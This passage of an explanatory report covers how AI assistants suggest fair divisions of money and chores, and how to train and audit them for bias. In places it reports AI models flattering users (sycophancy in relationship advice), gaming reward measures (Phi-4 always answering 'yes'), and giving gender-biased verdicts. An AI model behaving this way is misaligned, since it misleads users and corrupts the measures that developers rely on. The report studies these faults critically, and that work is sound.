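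Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. It also improved in other areas of personal guidance, although the new training scenarios were about relationships. But Anthropic says it can't say how much the new training data contributed, because many things change between models and it had no otherwise identical model trained without this data.

The choice of conversations may also exaggerate the improvement. If some of them were Opus 4.6's own failures, the test makes that model look worse than it usually is. A model that has stopped calling Quinn lazy could also still compare only the couple's total hours.

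### Copying people's answers

A developer might skip the rule and train a model to copy what people consider fair. Han and colleagues tried this with their questions about pirates sharing treasure. They trained two small models on 1,190 human answers and tested them on 310 answers to scenarios the models hadn't seen. The table shows how often each model matched the human answer, and how often someone would match it by always giving the most common human answer to each question.

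| Question and what the pirate could see | Phi-4 before | Phi-4 after | Gemma 3 before | Gemma 3 after | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable? Own items | 56% | 79% | 33% | 71% | 89% |
| Acceptable? Everyone's items | 27% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| Acceptable? Everyone's items and valuations | 6% | 64% | 38% | 64% | 79% |
| Keep or swap? Everyone's items | 81% | 88% | 70% | 16% | 88% |
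| Keep or swap? Everyone's items and valuations | 61% | 54% | 58% | 18% | 66% |

Phi-4's scores for judging whether a share was acceptable rose a lot, but on the questions where it could see everyone's items, it had only switched from mostly answering "no" to answering "yes" every time. Gemma 3 ended up with the same two scores, so it probably did the same. On the questions about swapping, Gemma 3's accuracy fell by 54 and 40 percentage points.

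Han and colleagues conclude that the available data sets are too small. This is probably right, but the measure of success is also a problem. Suppose 80 of 100 people would accept a certain share. A model that always says yes matches a randomly chosen person 80% of the time. A model that says yes 80% of the time reflects the disagreement, but it matches only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A developer who rewards matches will therefore favour the model that ignores the minority, however much data there is.

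### Representing disagreement

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) says that training on people's preferences usually aims at an average and treats disagreement as noise. It defines three alternatives, the first named after the Overton window, the range of views the public considers acceptable.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | Example for the holiday house |
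|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents every reasonable answer | Shows the equal split and the splits by nights and by income |
| Steerable | Follows a perspective that someone specifies | Works out €200, €400 and €600 once the friends choose income |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Suggests equal shares in 60% of conversations if 60% of people favour them |

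An assistant for division requests mostly needs the first two, because it should mention the main alternatives and follow a criterion the parties have agreed on. The third is a poor way to answer an individual request, because Ana and Cleo could ask the same question and get different suggestions by chance. The third would be more useful for predicting how a group would vote.

A model can be good at one of these and bad at another. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 50 medical dilemmas to 25 doctors and 12 language models. In 24 of the dilemmas, at most 70% of the doctors supported the same option. The models often mentioned values on both sides, yet a typical model made the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. This consistency helps any one patient, but it also means that everyone who asks that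 model gets advice that leans the same way.

Developers also have to decide whose views count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows with a simple example that a model can predict a population's overall views correctly and still be wrong about every group in it. Suppose 80% of low earners and 20% of high earners favour splitting rent by income, and the two groups are equally large. A model that swaps these percentages still predicts correctly that half of all people favour it.

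Researchers have trained models for the first two kinds of pluralism. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded small models for covering many perspectives from a human-reviewed list and penalised near-duplicates. One model's average coverage score rose to 47, compared with 27 for the untrained version when prompted to give several perspectives. When a user asks how to divide something, the penalty would discourage a model from presenting "by nights" and "by length of stay" as two ideas.

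Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, studied how well models adapt to examples. Ordinary training to follow instructions made models worse at this in 35 of 76 comparisons and better in only 7. The researchers then trained models on sequences of answers, often all from one person, to predict the next answer from the earlier ones. This usually restored the lost ability and sometimes improved on it. An assistant with this skill could learn a family's usual way of splitting bills from the last five. But that split might reflect the family always giving in to the eldest brother, so the assistant should suggest it without assuming that everyone considers it fair.

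### Learning which questions to ask

Ordinary training often grades one reply at a time, so an immediate answer tends to score better than a question. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead simulated how the conversation would continue, with another language model playing the user. A reply earned a higher reward if the later conversation reached the user's goal, kept the user engaged and didn't take too many words. When 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used the original model.

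The trained model also asked more needless questions. One user complained of having to repeat information. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) addressed this problem with separate rewards for when to ask and what to ask. Their model gained 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous question and lost 0.3 for answering one directly or for asking about a clear question. Another reward depended on how much the user's answer helped a fixed reference model predict the correct solution.

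| Model | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Asks when the question is clear |
|---|---|---|
| *Tested by Wu and colleagues* | | |
| Original model | 16% | 10% |
| CollabLLM | 53% | 28% |
| *Tested by Li and colleagues* | | |
| Told to ask first | 100% | 100% |
| Told to choose whether to ask | 33% | 41% |
| Trained on examples only | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with both rewards | 87% | 26% |

The two groups of researchers used different test questions, so the halves of the table aren't directly comparable. In the lower half, the model gave worse answers when told to ask first than when told never to ask. When it could choose, it asked about clear questions more often than about ambiguous ones. So telling a model to "ask if anything is unclear" is unlikely to be enough, at least for small models like these.

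Even the model with the best result in the table would annoy many users. Out of 100 questions in that data set, only 16 are ambiguous. The model would ask for clarification on 14 of those and on 22 of the 84 clear ones, so three in five of its requests would be needless. Not all of *CollabLLM*'s successors do better. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes a model that was right 78.2% of the time after asking questions, compared with 79.2% for one that never asked. For division requests, the penalty for a needless question should probably be larger when the sum is small.

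*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on what to ask. It defines a question's value as the best result the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, minus the best it can expect without asking. This is the reasoning behind asking Ana about nights, which avoided an average error of €40.

The researchers hid some of the details in descriptions of pictures and rewarded a small model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. After training, the model recovered 78% of the hidden details, up from 28%. Without asking questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the training had improved its questions rather than its guesses.

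In a study with 76 people, the trained model also produced images closer to the target than the untrained one did, although participants answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9. Its questions were about 21 words longer, but each round was still a minute and a half shorter. The participants decided when to stop. In simulations where the model decided, it stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

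The cake stall item would fit this method easily. The developer already has the full story, so a simulated Ben could know the hours and mention them only if the model asks. Unlike describing a picture, dividing something fairly may have no correct answer, so the reward should depend on whether the model finds the relevant facts, not on the split it reaches. The developer would still influence the criterion by choosing which facts to include. If none of the stories mention income, the model has no reason to learn to ask about it. The simulated Ben should also forget some of his friend's work, as real people do.

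### Rewards that teach the wrong lesson

After all of this training, a model might still suggest equal splits by reflex. If equal shares are a good answer to 80% of the requests, a model that always suggests them will score well, just as Phi-4 did by always saying yes. A developer can prevent this by grading requests in pairs that differ in one fact, such as whether Ben and his friend worked the same hours. The model gets credit only if both replies are right, so it gets none for that pair if it ignores the hours.

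The sample rubric has its own flaw. Suppose a third reply explains five ways to divide the €100 and points out that the hours could matter, but doesn't suggest an amount. It would get no points for a usable amount or for length, but it would still get 6 points on the other criteria and score higher than reply A, which Ben would probably find more useful. Training on this rubric could therefore produce long lists of options. The developer could fix this by requiring a suggested amount for requests like this one, where little is at stake and the friends can easily change their minds.

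The grader may also share the model's bias. If both default to equal shares, the grader may fail to flag a reply that leaves out the hours. Anthropic's method has this weakness because one instance of Claude graded another. A grader from another company helps only partly, since it may have been trained on much of the same text.

Two graders can also disagree about something as simple as which criterion an answer used. Han and colleagues had two models from different developers identify the criterion behind each of 4,478 answers, and the models agreed 77.5% of the time. In some of the disagreements, one model named the criterion that the division happened to satisfy instead of the one in the answer's reasoning. A grader that made this mistake with Ben's request could credit a reply for considering the hours when it only happened to suggest the same amounts as a reply that had considered them.

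Ordinary software can do some of the grading by checking that the amounts add up to €100 and that the model gives Ben and his friend the same figures when each asks. People should grade a sample of the rest. Some of these graders should read only Ben's account and others only his friend's, because a grader who has heard one side may make the same mistake as the model.

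## Auditing how an assistant divides

Developers test an assistant before they release it, but anyone who can send it messages can also audit it. The auditor writes pairs of requests that differ in one feature, sends each request in a new conversation and compares the shares.

| What differs | Example of a pair | Should the shares change? |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Pia asks about the housework, or Quinn does | No |
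| Names and implied gender | Pia and Quinn swap names but keep their hours | No |
| Order of mention | "Ana, Ben and Cleo", or "Cleo, Ben and Ana" | No |
| Wording | "Split this fairly", or "What's a fair split?" | No |
| Language | The same request in English or German | No, if both versions state the country |
| An irrelevant fact | Ben supports Liverpool, or Everton | No |
| A relevant fact | Ana baked for eight hours, or for six | Yes, under a split by hours |

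An assistant that always gave everyone equal shares would pass the first six tests but fail the last, because it would ignore Ana's extra hours. That is as serious a fault as favouring whoever is typing.

Whether a fact is relevant depends on the criterion for the split. If Ana and Ben have agreed to divide the profits of their cake stall by hours worked, Ana's share has to change with her hours. If they haven't agreed on anything, an equal split is defensible whether or not their hours are equal, so the auditor can require only that the assistant mention the hours when they differ. The auditor should write down the expected answers before reading any replies, because it's easy to justify a split after seeing it.

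### Changing only one thing

Pia writes "I do 5 hours and Quinn does 7", and Quinn writes "I do 7 hours and Pia does 5". These requests differ in both who is asking and whose hours come first, so each dispute needs four versions, in which each partner asks once with their own hours first and once with the other's first. All four must contain the same facts, because real users leave out different facts and an assistant may be right to answer their accounts differently.

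Changing a name can have side effects too. If Quinn becomes a woman, the couple becomes a same-sex couple, and the assistant might be reacting to that. Automatic rewriting also makes mistakes. In a test described below, a language model changed the genders in thousands of posts, but in a sample of 50, the writer's gender came out as intended only 92% of the time, so somebody should read a sample of the pairs before the audit starts.

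Translations need the same check, and there is little evidence about how language affects shares. Rinki, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Purdah and Patriarchy*, had an older model write stories, to-do lists and descriptions of hobbies for imaginary people in ten South Asian languages. Women's to-do lists used words such as "clean" and "chore", while men's were weakly linked to "responsibility". These associations are a reason to audit chore requests in those languages, but the researchers neither asked the model to divide anything nor compared the results with English.

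A pair of requests can also look too much like a test. Lukk found that models often split money equally when requests differ only in the names. Lukk therefore put different stories in the same prompt and rotated the names, so that each group's names appeared equally often with each story across the audit. The task also affects the results. Models favoured ethnic minorities when rating requests for aid one at a time, but penalised some of the same groups when ranking requests side by side. An audit of division requests should therefore ask for a division, since ratings could show the opposite bias.

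### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Share gap | A party's average share in one version, minus the same party's average share in the other |
| Reversal rate | Percentage of pairs in which a different party gets the larger share |
| Arithmetic errors | Percentage of replies whose amounts don't add up, or don't follow the criterion they name |
| Criterion stated | Percentage of replies with amounts that also name the criterion |
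| Needed question asked | Percentage of requests lacking an important fact in which the assistant asks for it |

The first two measures can give conflicting results. If Pia gets 70% of some prize money when she asks and 54% when Quinn asks, the gap is 16 percentage points, but she gets the larger share both times. If she gets 51% and 49%, the gap is only 2 points, but the larger share goes to Quinn when he asks, which counts as a reversal. Reversals matter most when the resource can't be split. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) describes a simulated hospital ward with a fixed number of places, where 6.9% of 1,152 pairs of matching cases ended in different outcomes. Dividing the decision among several AI agents reduced this only to 6.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

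Checking that the amounts add up catches only some arithmetic errors. For example, €500, €400 and €300 add up to the €1,200 for the holiday house but don't split it by nights. The last measure should also be paired with the percentage of complete requests in which the assistant asks a question anyway.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor writes 200 disputes over money and sends each one to the assistant twice, once from each side. In each dispute, the auditor picks one party at random to follow. That party gets 58% of the money on average when it asks and 42% when the other party asks, so the share gap is 16 points. With a €1,000 prize, the party would get €160 more by being the one who asks. For a burden such as rent, an assistant that favours the person asking would give them a smaller share, so the auditor has to reverse the gap's sign before combining the two kinds of request.

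If the standard deviation of the gap across the 200 pairs is 20 points, the standard error of the average is 20/√200, or about 1.4 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 2.8 points, so the true average gap probably lies between 13.2 and 18.8. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. Even so, if the gaps follow a bell curve, a person would do worse when they asked than when the other party asked in about a fifth of the pairs.

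This calculation assumes 200 separate disputes. If the auditor wrote only ten disputes and made 20 pairs from each by changing the names and amounts, pairs from the same dispute would probably get similar replies. In the worst case, the audit has only ten independent results, and the interval grows to more than 12 points either way. An auditor who tests seven features with five measures makes 35 comparisons, and one or two of them will probably look significant by chance.

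### Who is right in a couple's dispute?

Levy, Adler and colleagues used an early version of this method in *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024). They wrote 29 disputes between married partners. In one, a partner thinks their spouse should clean the house, but the spouse wants to hire a cleaner. They filled in women's, men's and gender-neutral names in all nine pairings, with 20 pairs of names for each, which made 5,220 prompts. They then had 13 models choose which partner was right.

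A verdict for the first-named partner scores −1, and a verdict for the second scores 1. If S(a, b) is the average score when the first name comes from group *a* and the second from group *b*, the bias towards *a* is

B(a, b) = S(b, a) − S(a, b)

Suppose a model sides with the woman in 60% of disputes when her name comes first and 70% when it comes second. Then S(women, men) is −0.2, S(men, women) is 0.4, and the bias towards women is 0.6 on a scale from −2 to 2. A model that always chose the first name would score −1 in both orders, so its bias would be zero. Swapping the names also cancels out any advantage one partner has from a better argument, because each argument is made once by a woman and once by a man.

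Every model favoured women's names over men's, with gender-neutral names in between. GPT-4o's score of 0.386 means it sided with the woman in about 60% of disputes between a woman and a man. The most biased model, OpenAI's older text-davinci-002, did so in about 82%, and the least biased, Llama 2 70B, in about 55%. For the four disputes about chores, the average across all models was about 66%.

The main weakness is that the prompt ended with "You must select 1 or 2", and the researchers reworded it if a model declined. In ordinary use, an assistant could suggest a compromise or ask who does the cooking. Levy and colleagues also used a setting that makes a model give its most likely answer, so a slight preference would produce the same answer as a strong one. The results show which option the models tend to favor, but not how many hours of cleaning a real couple would end up with.

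### What newer tests add

*GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025) tested 12 mostly newer models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the same disputes. The models scored between 0.13 and 0.63 on a scale from 0 (no gender gap) to 1, and they still tended to favor women. Levy and colleagues used a different scale, so these scores can't show whether the bias has grown. No model scored above 0.10 on any test about hiring, medical questions or decisions such as loans. A company that has audited its model for hiring bias therefore can't assume that the model treats husbands and wives alike.

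*Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the narrator's gender separately from that of the other party's, using four versions of each of 11,270 real disputes from Reddit. Depending on the model, changing one person's gender changed 5% to 19% of verdicts, and 64% to 73% of those changes favoured women.

Random variation could account for many of the changes. When the researchers ran 150 posts five times each, GPT-5 mini gave its most common verdict 90% to 93% of the time. At that rate, two runs of the same post would disagree roughly 10% to 20% of the time, while changing the gender altered only 10.7% of its verdicts. But random changes should favour men and women equally, and 73% of GPT-5 mini's changes favoured women. An auditor should also repeat identical requests to get a baseline for the reversal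 rate.

The other party's gender mattered more than the writer's. Models were somewhat more lenient towards women who described their own behaviour, but much more likely to blame a writer whose behaviour affected a woman. The second effect was larger in disputes about housework for GPT-5 mini and Qwen-32B. It also persisted in all four models when the researchers left out romantic couples, so same-sex relationships can't fully explain it. If these findings also apply when an assistant divides chores, it might tell Quinn to do more partly because his partner, Pia, is a woman.

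*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let ten models reply freely to 1,298 scenarios instead of forcing a verdict. In each scenario, the writer admits to bad behaviour, such as secretly spending a couple's shared budget, and asks whether it was reasonable. In disputes between partners, the models' score for putting all the blame on the writer was on average 23 points higher for men than for women. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, scored 90% for men and 68% for women. Models that reasoned before answering were no more even-handed.

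The gap was only about 6 points in public disputes, where the prompt didn't include the other person's gender. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that the other person's gender matters more, although the public disputes were also about different things.

Bias against men can do serious harm if a man is in danger. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026) reports that a Llama model recognised abuse in 40% of posts when both people were women, but in 31% of the same posts when a man described a woman's behaviour. An audit should therefore include a version in which Quinn writes that Pia checks his bank account and flies into a rage.

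### An audit of actual shares

These tests measure blame, but Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (*Gender Bias in LLMs*, 2026) asked for actual shares. They asked four models how much time each parent should have with the children after a divorce under Czech law. They told the models that one parent had a particular problem, and ran each version 20 times. The parents were called either Adam and Eve or "Parent1" and "Parent2", with the same facts in the same positions. The table shows the average share that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the parent with the problem.

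| The parent's problem | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 50% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| Injecting drugs | 19% | 5% | 19% | 10% |
| Violence towards the other parent | 27% | 68% | 29% | 30% |
| Moving the children away without consent | 29% | 70% | 34% | 65% |

The neutral labels serve as a control. In the story in the last row, Eve and Parent2 took parental leave and earn less. Parent2 also gets far more than Parent1, so most of Eve's advantage seems to come from something other than her name. For violence, the neutral labels make almost no difference, so the names seem to account for nearly all of the 41-point gap.

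A simpler possible explanation is that the model sometimes gave the wrong parent's percentage, since Eve's 68% and 70% are close to 100% minus Adam's share. Harašta and colleagues mostly kept only the extracted figures, which makes this hard to check. They call the results preliminary and ran no significance tests. An auditor should save the complete replies and check which person each number belongs to.

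About 13% of the replies contained no usable share. Missing answers can distort an audit if an assistant declines to answer one version more often than the other, so the auditor should report them separately for each version.

### Telling the assistant to ignore names

An obvious response to a large gap is to tell the model to ignore gender. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this on yes-or-no decisions such as loans and promotions. They compared each answer with the model's answer to the same case with race and gender left out.

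Instructions reduced the average bias towards particular groups but didn't remove it. They also moved individual answers further from the blind ones. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 what it would have decided had it not known the person's race and gender, the average distance rose from 3.85 to 9.24 on a log-odds scale. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in a share gap, so auditors should also report the average size of the change, ignoring its direction.

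Letting the model consult a copy of itself that saw only the redacted case worked better and greatly reduced its bias towards the user. For a division request, software could replace the names Pia and Quinn with "Party A" and "Party B" and hide who is asking. It would have to keep facts such as a pregnancy, which could matter for dividing the housework even though it reveals one party's gender.

### Comparing the assistant with people

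An auditor can use a matched pair to show that an assistant is inconsistent without knowing the right answer. To find out whether the assistant's divisions seem fair, the auditor can ask people to divide the same things and compare the results. Han and colleagues recommend reporting the assistant's agreement with people separately for cases where people agree with each other and cases where they don't.

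Suppose an audit has 100 requests. On 60 of them, 95% of people choose the same division, and on the other 40, people split evenly between two divisions. The highest possible score is 77%, which is how often an assistant that always gives the most popular answer would match a randomly chosen person. Another assistant scores 65%, only 12 points lower. But if it matches people half the time on the contested requests, it must match them 75% of the time on the other 60, which is 20 points below what is possible.

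On contested requests, it's more useful to check whether the assistant mentions both popular divisions. An audit should include these requests, because irrelevant features may influence the assistant's answers to them the most. Sharma and colleagues used only disputes on which at least 70% of Reddit users agreed. Even among those, users agreed slightly less on the posts whose verdicts changed with gender than on the rest.

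People should also judge matched pairs, with each person seeing only one version so that nobody notices the swap. If they favour women's names as much as the assistant does, that may help explain where the bias came from, but it doesn't make the assistant's answers fair to Quinn.

### Checking the grader

Software can extract the amounts from a reply, but recognising a criterion for the division or a useful question usually takes a person or another language model. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o label whether each reply mentioned the other person in a conflict and considered their perspective, then checked its labels against experts' labels. Narrow yes-or-no questions like these are easier to check than a score for fairness.

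Si and colleagues went further and checked their grader, Gemini 3 Pro, against both another model and people. When they replaced it with GPT-5.4, the gender gap was in the same direction in 97.5% of 120 comparisons. Three people then compared 200 pairs of replies without knowing the writer's gender or which model had replied. The grader agreed with the majority of them 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the measure. These figures aren't directly comparable, because averages are easier to agree on than single pairs, but agreement between two models is not enough to show that people would agree too.

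An auditor should check the grader's accuracy separately on each version of the requests. Suppose an assistant states its criterion in 80% of replies in both English and Hindi, but the grader misses 10% of these statements in English and 30% in Hindi. The audit would report 72% for English and 56% for Hindi, a 16-point gap caused by the grader's errors. When the versions differ in the parties' gender, hiding the parties' names from the grader guards against the same problem.

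### Monitoring real conversations

Real requests are messier than test cases. Users forget facts, argue with the answer and come back the next day with a new bill. A developer can have software check a sample of real conversations and measure how often the assistant gets the arithmetic wrong, doesn't name the criteria it used or fails to ask a question it should have asked. These rates can reveal faults that test cases miss.

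The share gap is harder to monitor because each conversation happens only once. Comparing the advice that women and men receive would be misleading. Women do more unpaid work on average, so an assistant that more often told women they were doing too much could be right. The developer would also have to guess users' genders, which is intrusive. A better method is to base an artificial dispute on a real one, write it from both sides and give the assistant both versions.

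That still means using somebody's story. Ana can agree to share her conversation, but it may contain Cleo's salary, and Cleo was never asked. Removing names may not protect the people involved, because Marta's family would recognise a request about three siblings, a disabled brother and a €60,000 gift towards a house. Changing those details protects them better but can change which division is fair.

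A developer can limit the harm by using only conversations that users have agreed to share, deleting them after a set time and publishing totals only for large groups. These limits weaken the evidence. People who agree to share may not be typical, and the grader's mistakes are harder to catch if few people read the conversations. For most questions about names and sides, artificial pairs give clearer answers without exposing anyone.

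### Consistent but unfair

Suppose an assistant always divides housework equally and ignores paid work. Pia and Quinn would get the same answer whoever asked, in any language and under any names, so the share gap would be zero, but Pia would still work far more hours in total than Quinn. An auditor who thought paid work was irrelevant would count this as a success. Auditors should therefore publish the list of facts they consider relevant, preferably after people with different views of fairness have discussed it.

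Han and colleagues similarly argue that a model that applies one strict rule is easy to audit but doesn't represent people who disagree about the rule.

An audit also can't rule out bias in requests it didn't include. Pikuliak considers ruling it out practically impossible, because a model can behave differently in situations that look alike. Finding no bias in 200 rent disputes is weak evidence that the assistant will divide inheritances without bias, and a result from one app may not hold in another whose operator has told the assistant to split everything equally. Auditors need to repeat the tests when the developer updates the model or the operator changes the assistant's instructions.
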